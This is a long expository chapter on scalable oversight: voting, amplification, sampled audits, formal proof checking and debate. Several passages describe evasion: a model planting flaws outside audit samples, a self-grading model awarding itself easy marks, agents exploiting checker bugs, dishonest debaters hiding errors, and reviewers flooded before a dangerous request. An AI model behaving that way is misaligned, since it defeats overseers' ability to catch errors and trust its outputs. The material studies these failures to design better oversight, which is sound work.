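T(n) counts each judgement once, as if the overseer were always right. Take the tree with a fan-out of 4 and 4,096 leaves, which has 5,461 nodes. An overseer who is wrong 5% of the time makes about 273 mistakes in it. If one mistake anywhere spoils the answer at the root, the final answer is almost certain to be wrong. Even the supply agreement's 21 nodes would all be right only 34% of the time. (These figures are computed.)

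Some ways of combining answers still give the right result after a few mistakes, but in many reviews a single mistake can make the result wrong. If the lawyer wants to know whether every part of the agreement is safe to sign, one missed defect or one false alarm can change the answer.

### Repeating each judgement

The simplest remedy is to put the same question to several overseers and take the majority answer. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 13 is wrong about once in a million questions. The chance of any wrong majority among the 5,461 nodes is then 0.56%. With 11 overseers it would be about 3%. The price is 70,993 judgements. At five minutes each, the review grows from 455 hours to about 5,900, or almost three years of full-time work. (All computed.)

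The number of repeats, r, grows slowly with the size of the task. Suppose each judgement is wrong with probability e, which is below ½. By a standard bound, the majority is wrong with probability at most (4e(1 − e))^(r/2). When e is 5%, the expression in brackets is 0.19, so every two extra judgements shrink the bound by a factor of more than five. In a tree with N nodes, the chance of any wrong majority is at most N times the bound. To keep it below a small target δ, it is enough that

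r ≥ 2 ln(N/δ) / ln(1/(4e(1 − e)))

N grows as n^(log_b a), so log N grows in proportion to log n, and so does r, the number of judgements each node needs. This raises the total from n^(log_b a) to n^(log_b a) × log n. The bound is slightly cautious, giving 16 judgements where the exact calculation gives 13.

The size of the whole tree determines r, so the leaves need as many repeats as the root. Repeating only the judgements near the top would save a lot of time, but most of the mistakes would remain because three quarters of the nodes are leaves.

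A tree with 256 times as many leaves needs 19 judgements per node instead of 13. The reliability of each overseer matters much more, as these computed values for the tree with 5,461 nodes show:

| Chance that one judgement is wrong | Judgements needed per node | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 38,227 |
| 5% | 13 | 70,993 |
| 10% | 21 | 114,681 |
| 20% | 49 | 267,589 |
| 30% | 123 | 671,703 |

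If the work in the tree already grows more slowly than the work of direct checking, the extra logarithmic factor doesn't change that, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of n. But when the parts divide up a text and direct checking takes work proportional to its length, the logarithm makes the tree's work grow faster than that of direct checking. If three people each read the whole document and are each wrong 5% of the time, their majority is right 99.3% of the time (computed), however long the document is. But people may be wrong far more than 5% of the time about a very long document, which is the reason for splitting it.

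Overseers can settle most questions with fewer than 13 judgements by answering one at a time and stopping when one answer is k votes ahead. With a 5% error rate, k = 5 is enough for this tree and takes about 5.6 judgements per node on average, which cuts the total to about 30,300 (computed). The k needed still grows with log n.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this stopping rule in a system called MAKER on the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER chose each move with a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model received only the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs.

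The model's error rate was around one in 1,000, so a single pass would have contained roughly 1,000 wrong moves (computed), any one of which would have spoiled the solution. MAKER accepted a move only when it was three votes ahead of every alternative, and solved the whole puzzle without an error.

If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it is the first to lead by k votes with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With one error in 1,000 and a required lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps (computed). For a task of s steps, Meyerson and colleagues derive that the lead must grow as log s and the total cost as s log s, which is the same extra factor of log s as in the tree. In the actual run, the first three votes settled nearly every step, so protection against mistakes roughly tripled the cost.

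Voting worked because the steps were tiny. If one call produced many moves, separate attempts would seldom match in full, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. This is a reason to keep leaves small even when an overseer could manage larger ones.

The puzzle is a favourable case because each step has one right answer, answers are easy to compare, and the researchers supplied the strategy. The steps also form a chain rather than a tree. A smaller experiment on multiplying large numbers came closer to a supervision tree because models voted on how to split each problem, on the pieces, and on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones.

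### Mistakes that reviewers share

All these calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but even MAKER's reviewers didn't quite do so. If they had, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers kept answers that were too long or badly formatted, so they discarded such answers. One step still needed 18 votes before the correct move won. The model saw the discs on each peg listed from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the paper prints for this step, it mistook the bottom disc of one peg for the top one.

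Repetition can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If all reviewers are wrong about the same 1% of nodes, the tree with 5,461 nodes contains about 55 wrong answers however often they vote. To keep the chance of any error below 1%, they would have to share a mistake on fewer than one question in 540,000. When most reviewers are wrong, though not all, voting does harm. On a question that 60% of lawyers get wrong, a single lawyer is right 40% of the time, but a majority of 13 is right only 23% of the time. (These figures are computed.)

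Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect many shared mistakes in the review of AI-generated research. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. A second reviewer with the same blind spots will probably miss them too. The AI systems that produce the research also share training data and methods, so many reassuring papers can be wrong for the same reason, like the four reports that all relied on one guess about the governing law.

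Reviewers can also inherit mistakes from the work they build on. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. They conclude that independent judges who read the neglected evidence could have caught many of these errors. In a supervision tree, a second lawyer should therefore start from the contract rather than from the first lawyer's notes, so every repeat review takes the full reading time.

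### Questions on which experts disagree

For some leaves, it isn't clear what counts as a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current oversight protocols rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask. Their example of a difficult subtask is deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next AI system is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). A wrong judgement could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment.

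*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) measures this kind of disagreement on 125 actions by coding agents, such as running commands or editing files. Language models playing different personas judged which actions were risky, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less often.

Adding votes helps little when a question divides the profession. If 55% of lawyers consider an indemnity reasonable and 45% don't, two panels of 13 would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time (computed). A much larger panel would reliably find the more common view, but that view may still be wrong. Reporting the split would often be more useful, since a company might well want to know that its lawyers were divided seven to six. But the lawyer at the next node would then have to combine uncertain answers, which takes longer than combining plain verdicts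 and increases the local cost.

### Tired reviewers

Asking reviewers for more judgements adds to their workload, which may make each judgement less reliable. If the extra work raises the error rate from 5% to 10%, each node needs 21 judgements instead of 13, which adds still more work. At 20%, each node needs 49. Hiring more reviewers can stop this cycle, but the company still has to pay for all the hours.

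*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, describes how review can deteriorate. Reviewers start to trust the system's output instead of forming their own view, and when requests for approval are constant, they respond by reflex. This can go on long before any failure reveals it.

How quickly accuracy falls is much less certain. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) train a system to decide when to pass a case to a person, using simulated people who improve as they warm up and then tire. In one of their example curves, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and then falls towards 50%. On a yes-or-no question, 50% is no better than chance, so repeating the review would not help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* also simulates fatigue and finds that sending more actions to a human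 makes the system safer up to a point, then less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before submitting a dangerous one.

Evidence from real work is more reassuring. In English breast cancer screening, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms separately. The trial protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* notes that both normally go through a batch in the same order, so if they tire, they do so on the same cases. Their mistakes would then be shared rather than independent. The trial had the second specialist read the batch in reverse order, but this made no difference in short sessions.

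*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) then used the trial's data, which covered 360 specialists and more than a million women, to look for fatigue directly. The share of cancers the specialists found did not fall over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also worked faster, and they recalled fewer women for further tests (4.7% at the start, compared with 3.2% at the 200th case), mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss did find a small decline, with about 5% fewer cancers detected after 100 cases.

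These were experts at a familiar task who chose their own pace and breaks. Someone who has to approve an AI agent's actions as they arrive has less control. They may be more like the Royal Air Force observers in early laboratory studies, whose performance dropped after half an hour of watching a clock hand for unusual jumps. Putting either a steep fatigue curve or none at all into T(n) would be a mistake without measuring the reviewers in question.

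### Mistakes that build up towards the root

A reviewer can judge correctly what they saw and still pass on a mistake from a lower level. In the book study, errors added up from level to level, and Wu and colleagues found that people rated the summaries of whole books significantly lower than the output of any individual subtask.

Reviewers above the leaves saw only other summaries, so they could give a good rating to a faithful summary of a mistaken one. Thirteen reviewers would probably have rated it as highly as one would. Wu and colleagues think consulting the original text might have helped. But when the parts divide up the text, routinely rereading it at every level would add a second logarithmic factor to the total cost, because the number of levels and the number of repeated reviews each contribute one.

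Reviewers also agreed with each other less when the input summaries were less coherent, so an error rate of 5% at the leaves could become much higher near the root. Extra votes there add little work because there are so few nodes. In the tree with 5,461 nodes, taking 49 judgements instead of 13 at each of the top 21 nodes adds only about 1% to the total (computed). But the extra reviewers would still be reading the same poor summaries, so it makes more sense to spend the time finding mistakes lower down.

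### How much human review a reliability target takes

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an AI system's work people must review for it to reach a chosen level of reliability. The researchers gave 16 AI systems the same 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence rating. A clinician would review verdicts below a confidence threshold, and the rest would stand.

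The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, a system and its human reviewers together had to be right at least 76% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence. The researchers assumed that clinicians would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, but no clinician reviewed any.

Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of review. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time without help and needed a clinician for 39.2% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time and needed one for 29.6%, because its stated confidence better indicated which answers were wrong. Among all the systems that passed, the share of cases needing a clinician ranged from 21.3% to 100%.

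Reviewer mistakes affect whether a system passes and limit how high it can score. GPT-5.4 would pass only if clinicians resolved at least 80.5% of their cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 would pass at 67.7%. When Chatrath and colleagues raised the target from 76% to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a clinician. Because clinicians were assumed to resolve 90% of their cases, no system could score above 90% with a single review per case.

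These targets are for one case at a time, and a tree needs many answers to be right together. If mistakes are independent, 16 leaves that are each right 76% of the time are all right only 1.2% of the time. A clinician with 90% accuracy on every leaf would raise that to 19%. Three independent clinicians per leaf, deciding by majority, would raise it to 63%, but this takes 48 reviews, compared with about five when clinicians see only 30% of the leaves. (These figures are computed.)

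## Can a trained model or a program do most of the checking in the tree?

Repeating judgements makes a tree more reliable, but it multiplies the effort of checking, which already grows with the number of nodes. People could instead judge a small share of the nodes and leave the rest to a trained model or an ordinary program. Amplification uses a trained model.

### The training loop

If X, the model that answers the subquestions in amplification, learned only from answers that a person had combined, every training example would take up the person's time. Christiano and colleagues avoid this with a second model, H′, that learns to imitate the person. Four processes run side by side:

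1. The person answers some questions with X's help, and a program records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the subanswers.
3. H′ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the resulting answers, which is the distillation step.

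In the contract example, once the lawyer has judged a few thousand 40-page parts with X's help, H′ might do the lawyer's job well enough to judge hundreds of thousands more. After X has learned from those verdicts, the lawyer can move on to whole agreements.

H′ only has to split questions and combine answers, which is easier than X's task, so it should need far fewer examples. But it has to keep learning throughout, because X's answers change as X improves, and H′ needs up-to-date records of how the person responds to them.

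### Labels per level instead of nodes

Each round of training adds only one level of splitting, so the person's total effort is the number of labels per level times the number of levels.

The difference can be enormous. A binary tree of depth 99 has about 10³⁰ nodes, but with perfect learning, 99 rounds would be enough to approximate it. At 1,000 labels per round and five minutes per label, that takes 8,250 hours, or about four years of one person's work. If imperfect learning made every round 100 times as expensive, it would take about 400 years of work, which a large organisation could still pay for. (These figures are computed.)

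With a fixed shrink factor, the number of levels grows as log n. If each level needs the same number of labels, the person's effort also grows as log n, whatever the fan-out.

Training a model saves effort on small trees only if the same model checks many of them. The tree with 4,096 leaves has seven levels, so at 1,000 labels per level, training takes 7,000 labels, more than the 5,461 judgements in the tree itself.

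Errors are a more serious problem. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that this kind of training reaches HCH, the idealised tree of people, only with unlimited data, model size and training time. A real model learns each level imperfectly, and the next level builds on the result. If every answer depends on two subanswers and one wrong subanswer spoils it, the error rate roughly doubles with each level. A model that starts with one error in a million would be wrong about 65% of the time after 20 levels (computed), long before level 99. A deeper tree needs some way to correct mistakes between levels, such as repeated votes or a model that learns a general rule more accurate than its examples.

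### What the 2018 experiments found

On the five toy problems, amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the expert, while ordinary supervised learning, which trains the model directly on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification reduced the demands on the expert by a factor of around a thousand. X still trained on a huge number of examples, but H′ and X produced them. Amplification also took somewhat more training steps than supervised learning and about twice as much computation per question.

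For permutation powering, the expert answered 7,000 queries. A complete tree for the largest power, 63, contains 31 splits, so the expert could have handled about 226 complete trees with the same effort (computed). The trained model saves the expert time once it has answered more questions than that, counting one question per tree.

These were favourable conditions. The program that stood in for the person had none of a person's fatigue or inconsistency. It also received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where a permutation sends a single item, so the answers at the leaves were always right. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would split them.

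Even so, accuracy fell with depth. X was always less accurate than the combination of H′ and X that it was imitating. At each depth, that combination was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. The losses were small, but permutation powering has only five depths, from squares and cubes up to powers between 32 and 63. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what would happen after 20 levels.

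### Training on one corner of the tree

If the work is much the same at every level, people may not need to label every level. Wu and colleagues tested this in the book study by training some models only on the "first subtree" of each book, which consists of the 10 to 13 opening passages and the one node that combines their summaries. This subtree contains about 5% or 6% of the nodes in a typical book's tree (computed).

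These models summarised whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree. On BookSum, a benchmark of book summaries, the large first-subtree model scored 43.2 for word overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 41.5 for the large full-tree model. The full-tree model scored slightly higher on a measure of similarity in meaning.

The task probably explains much of this, because every node requires a short summary of some text, in the same format, whether that text comes from the book or from other summaries. Wu and colleagues also found that one model trained for all levels worked better than separate models for the bottom two levels.

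But the result is partly due to poor full-tree training. Wu and colleagues called the full-tree models "disappointing", and the last large one was noticeably worse than the one before it. One suspected cause is that a model's summaries change as it trains, so the nodes above receive text unlike anything in their own training. This mismatch grows towards the top of the tree. Changes in the summaries can also help, since extra training on the leaves generally led to better-rated summaries one level up.

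Only slightly more than 5% of even the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, and on average they were significantly worse than summaries written by people. The trees also had only three levels above the leaves, so the first-subtree models had to generalise two levels beyond their training. A contract review would be a harder test, because deciding whether to sign an agreement is a different kind of task from finding a liability cap in ten pages.

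### Experiments with current models

More recent experiments go deeper and use stronger models, but programs or other AI models usually provide the training signal instead of people.

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on recursive language models, point out that a general-purpose model can already answer the leaf questions, which are ordinary requests. The main difficulty is learning to act as the root. So they recorded how a 480-billion-parameter model split and combined tasks, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The training took only 48 hours on a single high-end chip, or the equivalent. This method is close to training H′, with a larger model in the role of the person.

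Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model to split short tasks and then tested it on tasks between 2 and 64 times longer. They trained only the root's behaviour. On the long tasks, the recursive system's success rose roughly in step with its success in training. The same model without the recursive system also improved on short tasks, but much less of that improvement carried over to long ones. They attribute this to each call in the recursive system receiving a short, familiar kind of text, however long the whole input is. On a task where they could check individual labels, accuracy was similarly high for short and long inputs.

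This works only if the model learns a way of splitting that suits texts of any length. Another system in the same tests also used sub-agents, but it had learned methods that worked on short texts and failed on long ones, such as reading fixed sections of the data and writing out long lists by hand.

The same paper describes a way to train a single node without running the tree beneath it. The model trains on easier, artificial tasks with made-up answers from its sub-agents. A model trained this way did 26.9% better on average across a set of difficult benchmarks and used about half as many tokens. People could label nodes the same way, but they would be responding to invented mistakes rather than the ones X really makes.

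Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained one model to act at every node of its own tree. In a crafting game, where making one item requires making others first, recipes were 4 to 6 levels deep in the training tasks and 7 to 9 levels deep in the hard test tasks. The trained agents delegated up to ten levels deep. Each node earned a reward for completing its own task and, in some experiments, also for the success of the subtasks it created. Gandhi and colleagues gave each depth the same total weight in training, because otherwise the many nodes near the bottom would have outweighed the few at the top.

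That method still needs a verdict on every node. In the crafting game, a program supplies it at almost no cost, but most tasks have no such program. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* tested how well a model can supply the verdicts itself. Before delegating a subtask, the model writes a list of success criteria, which it can't change later. A separate run of the same model then scores the result against the list. An outside judge, also a language model, is used only to train the model to write criteria. The judge marks several attempts at the same subtask as successes or failures, and the model learns to write criteria under which the successes score higher.

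In a text game where no program could check the subtasks, the results were:

| Training method | Calls to the outside judge | Final success rate | Hours if people judged, at five minutes each (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judge scores every node | 147,800 | 51.9% | 12,300 |
| Outside judge only trains the criteria | 35,790 | 65.1% | 3,000 |
| No outside judge | 0 | 51.1% | 0 |

The middle method also rewarded useful ways of splitting, which added almost five points to its success rate. A model that writes its own criteria and scores the results could learn to give itself easy marks, so the researchers kept an outside check. The experiments used only a small model and artificial games, so the fourfold saving may not carry over to legal work. Even if it did, 3,000 hours is about a year and a half of full-time work.

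A model that takes over the splitting can also create subtasks that fail to address the original question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered subtasks that an AI model had created. When the task was to detect deception by an AI assistant, every final answer was wrong. The subtasks were about the topic of the conversation, not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. For some logic puzzles, the model translated each statement into formal logic with complete confidence but created no subtask for solving the puzzle. People can answer every subtask correctly in such cases and still get the wrong result. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question which tasks are useful to split and how to keep the subtasks tied to the original purpose. An H′ that made this mistake would repeat it across the tree, and X would learn from the results.

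### Checking a random sample

Once a model does most of the checking, people can check a random sample of the nodes. If a share e of all nodes is wrong, the chance that s randomly chosen nodes are all correct is about (1 − e)^s. For e = 1% and s = 300, this is 4.9%. So an overseer who checks 300 random nodes and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

The size of the tree doesn't appear in this formula. At five minutes per node, the audit takes 25 hours whether the tree has 5,461 nodes or 5 million. Checking all 5,461 nodes would take 455 hours. If the overseer notices only 80% of the mistakes in the nodes they check, they need to check 373 nodes and find no mistakes to get the same assurance (computed).

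An error rate of 1% may still be too high, because it allows about 55 wrong answers in the tree with 5,461 nodes. If just one node is wrong, the audit has about a 5.5% chance of including it, and the overseer would need to check 5,188 nodes to have a 95% chance of finding it (computed). A random audit is therefore useful for a question such as "Do most of our supply agreements cap liability?", where a few wrong answers barely matter, but it is a poor way to find the one clause that makes an agreement unsafe to sign.

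Pooling audits across many reviews gives more assurance. If auditors checked about 16,400 nodes and found no mistakes, they could say with 95% confidence that the model makes fewer than one mistake per 5,461 nodes. That is as much work as checking three whole trees, but a company with thousands of agreements could spread it over all of them. The auditors would have to restart the count whenever the developer changed the model, and the result would be little evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of contract.

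Pooling also helps against a model that hides flaws on purpose. If the model put one bad node in every tree and the overseer audited 300 nodes each time, it would have about a 6% chance of getting through 50 reviews undetected (computed). By then the company might already have signed dozens of bad contracts. The overseer also has to choose the sample after the model has answered, so that the model can't behave well only on the nodes that will be audited.

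Nodes near the top of the tree should have a higher chance of selection. If every node had the same chance, three quarters of the sample would be leaves, and on average only about one of the 300 sampled nodes would come from the top three levels. Those levels have just 21 nodes, and an overseer could check them all in less than two hours (computed). When Wu and colleagues collected labels from full trees, they picked a random level first and then a random node on it, which made nodes on the upper levels much more likely to be chosen.

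Hubinger suggests letting the model replace the person part of the time, and more often when the model is confident. People then spend more of their time on cases where the model is unsure, but confident mistakes could go unnoticed. Part of the sample should stay random to catch them. The overseer should also check how the model split each sampled task, because a subtask the model left out can't be sampled.

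### Leaves that a program can check

Some answers don't need sampling because a program can check them all. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading the code at one line per second would take about 4,700 hours (computed), but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

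*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (the definitions and proved statements that make up the proof) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A second, independently written checker took about 28 minutes.

People still had to check that the proof was of the right statement. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, all have real part ½. The formal version is only a few lines long and was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. In a supervision tree, this would mean that people check the root and programs check everything below it. The human effort depends on the length of the statement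 and its definitions, so it would stay the same even if the proof were ten times as long.

Statements can be long too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully. Checking every line at a minute each would take 93 hours (computed). The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

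Small mistakes in stating a theorem also matter. The Xena post shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake is easier to miss when it leaves a weaker statement that can be proved. OpenAI published 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed the checker might have assumed so.

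AI has made formal proofs much easier to write, so reading statements is now a larger share of the human work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that an earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns packing spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

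The checking program needs checking as well. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found with the help of AI models, both in Lean's core and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had seen no agent try this without being asked. The community responded by running several independent checkers and building new ones with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. This takes a lot of expert work, but the same checkers can then be used for every later proof.

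Most legal questions have no formal statement. A program can check that every defined term has a definition and that the payments add up, but not whether an indemnity is reasonable. How much programs help depends on which parts of the review they take. In the tree with a fan-out of 4 and 5,461 nodes, if programs check 90% of the leaves, scattered throughout the tree, people still have to judge 1,775 nodes, and their work still grows in proportion to the length of the document.

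If programs can instead take over two of the four branches at every split, the fan-out for people falls to 2. People then check 127 nodes, and a document four times as long doubles their work. But programs must check 98% of the leaves, and an even larger share as documents grow. These figures are computed. This division works for mathematical proofs because every step below the statement is formal. In a contract, questions that need a lawyer's judgement can turn up in any branch.

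## Can the overseer check one path through the tree instead of every node?

When no program can check the answers, the overseer can still skip most of the tree if someone else knows which part to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, a protocol based on this idea in which two AI systems argue and the overseer judges a small disputed part.

In the contract example, one AI system, the *defender*, claims the 160-page agreement is safe to sign because each of its four parts is safe. A second system, the *challenger*, picks the part it considers unsafe. The defender splits that part into four ten-page pieces and claims each is safe. The challenger picks one piece, and the lawyer reads it. If the lawyer finds those ten pages safe, the defender wins. Otherwise, the challenger wins.

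If the agreement is safe, every piece is safe, and an honest defender wins no matter which piece the challenger picks. If the agreement is unsafe, at least one part is unsafe, and that part contains at least one unsafe piece. A challenger that recognises both the unsafe part and the unsafe piece within it leads the lawyer to that piece.

Only one subtask at each split goes any further, so the overseer's fan-out is 1. As in binary search, the effort then grows as log n if the effort at each node has a fixed limit. Suppose the lawyer needs ten minutes to confirm that a split covers everything and half an hour to read the final piece. The debate takes 50 minutes, compared with ten and a half hours for the whole tree. An agreement four times as long adds ten minutes to the debate and 32 hours to the tree. (These figures are computed.)

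The whole saving depends on the challenger finding the unsafe piece.

### How few bits the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little a judge needs to read when the challenger can always find the error. Their measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge can read and still reach the right verdict every time. The bits can come from the problem or from anything the debaters have written.

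The simplest bound is for a computation made of *gates*. Each gate takes two bits and produces one, for example a 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the computation has s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

The defender claims that the final result is 0 and writes down the output of every gate. The challenger claims that the result is 1 and points to a gate whose written output does not follow from its inputs. If the defender has written a 1 at the final gate, the challenger can point there instead. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then checks whether the gate is wrong by reading three more bits, its written output and its two inputs.

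The right side can always win. If the true result is 0, an honest defender writes the correct output for every gate, so the challenger has no error to point to. Now suppose the true result is 1. If every written output followed from its inputs, the gates that read the problem directly would be correct, then the gates they feed, and so on up to the final gate, which would show a 1. So either the final gate shows a 1 or some gate's output does not follow from its inputs, and the challenger can win by pointing to that gate.

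For a computation of a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds one more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. That is close to the minimum. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, can reach only about a million different positions across all possible runs. If every bit of an n-bit input might matter, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least log₂ n queries. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most a few queries.

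The upper bound can be higher because it depends on the size of the computation, not just the input. For a million-bit input, it is still only 43 bits if the number of gates is the square of the input length, and 63 if it is the cube (computed). The paper's main theorem extends the logarithmic growth to every problem that debate can efficiently decide, including problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but that may take exponential time.

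Most of the bits are an address that identifies which step to check. A person can read "gate 714,203" or "clause 90" in a few seconds, and the only substantial work is checking that one step, so an overseer's hours would hardly grow with the task. The defender has far more to do because it must write out the entire computation. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the growth remains logarithmic without that assumption, and whether debates between real language models show it.

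### Moving the work to the AI systems

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already designed debates for AI systems with limited computing power. If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, and a person answers a fixed number of questions however large T is. The honest debater can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

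One of the paper's examples is a language model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. The model, as defender, writes out its reasoning in full, a second model, the challenger, points to one faulty step, and a person judges that step. The protocol resembles the one with gates, except that some steps are questions of human judgement. The challenger can find a faulty step simply by going through all T steps and predicting how a person would answer each question. People answer questions only during training. Afterwards the models still debate, and the developer trusts the defender's answer unless the challenger objects.

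The person's effort no longer depends on the size of the tree, but the models still have to work through every leaf. They can easily do this for a tree with 5,461 nodes, but not for the depth-99 tree in the discussion of amplification, which has about 10³⁰ nodes. The reasoning also has to be in a form that a person could have checked from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that reasoning in this form can be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

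The fixed number of questions is much larger when people disagree. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves one out because of a flaw in the method. Reviewers may disagree about the flaw, so the defender states the share of reviewers who would see it, say three quarters. If the challenger disputes this figure, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with it.

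The number of judgements in the sample grows as K², where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on such judgements. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by up to one percentage point for every question, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. For some tasks K grows in proportion to T, so the protocol needs more judgements than there are steps. It saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

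Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step, because the judge has to test the defender's figure to within one part in 600. At five minutes each, the judgements would take about 1.7 million hours (both totals are computed). The constants come from a proof about growth rates, and a tighter analysis could probably lower them a lot. Still, even if the number of judgements stays constant as tasks grow, it may be too large for any company to pay for.

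### Flaws that nobody can find

The debaters can avoid writing out the whole argument by going back to splitting the claim and following one path. The challenger then has to know which branch contains the flaw without having searched them all.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that checking one path often fails. In tests with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. They had no fix for it, and thought it might be an important limit on amplification as well as debate.

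For example, suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find them. The defender claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. The challenger knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. If it guesses, it has a one in ten chance of being right, and the defender then splits the chosen range into ten more. After six levels, the challenger is still on the right path about once in a million debates (computed).

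When the challenger guesses wrong, the judge reaches a leaf where the defender's claim is true, so the defender wins. The judge cannot distinguish this debate from one with an honest defender.

A contract could raise the same difficulty. The challenger might conclude from the unusually low price that the supplier has shifted some large risk onto the buyer, but not know which clause does it. If one leaf among 4,096 is bad, a challenger that guesses leads the lawyer to it in only one debate out of 4,096, so the debate amounts to a random audit of single leaves.

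### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) changes the challenger's job from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. The defender then chooses a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, until a person's judgement settles the matter at the last level. The defender gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

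In the example with primes, the challenger gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. The defender can pick a range and say that 10% is too high. If the true answer for that range decided the score, the defender would gain 10 points nine times out of ten and lose 90 points one time out of ten, which averages to zero. So an argument no longer wins when it has a flaw that neither side can find.

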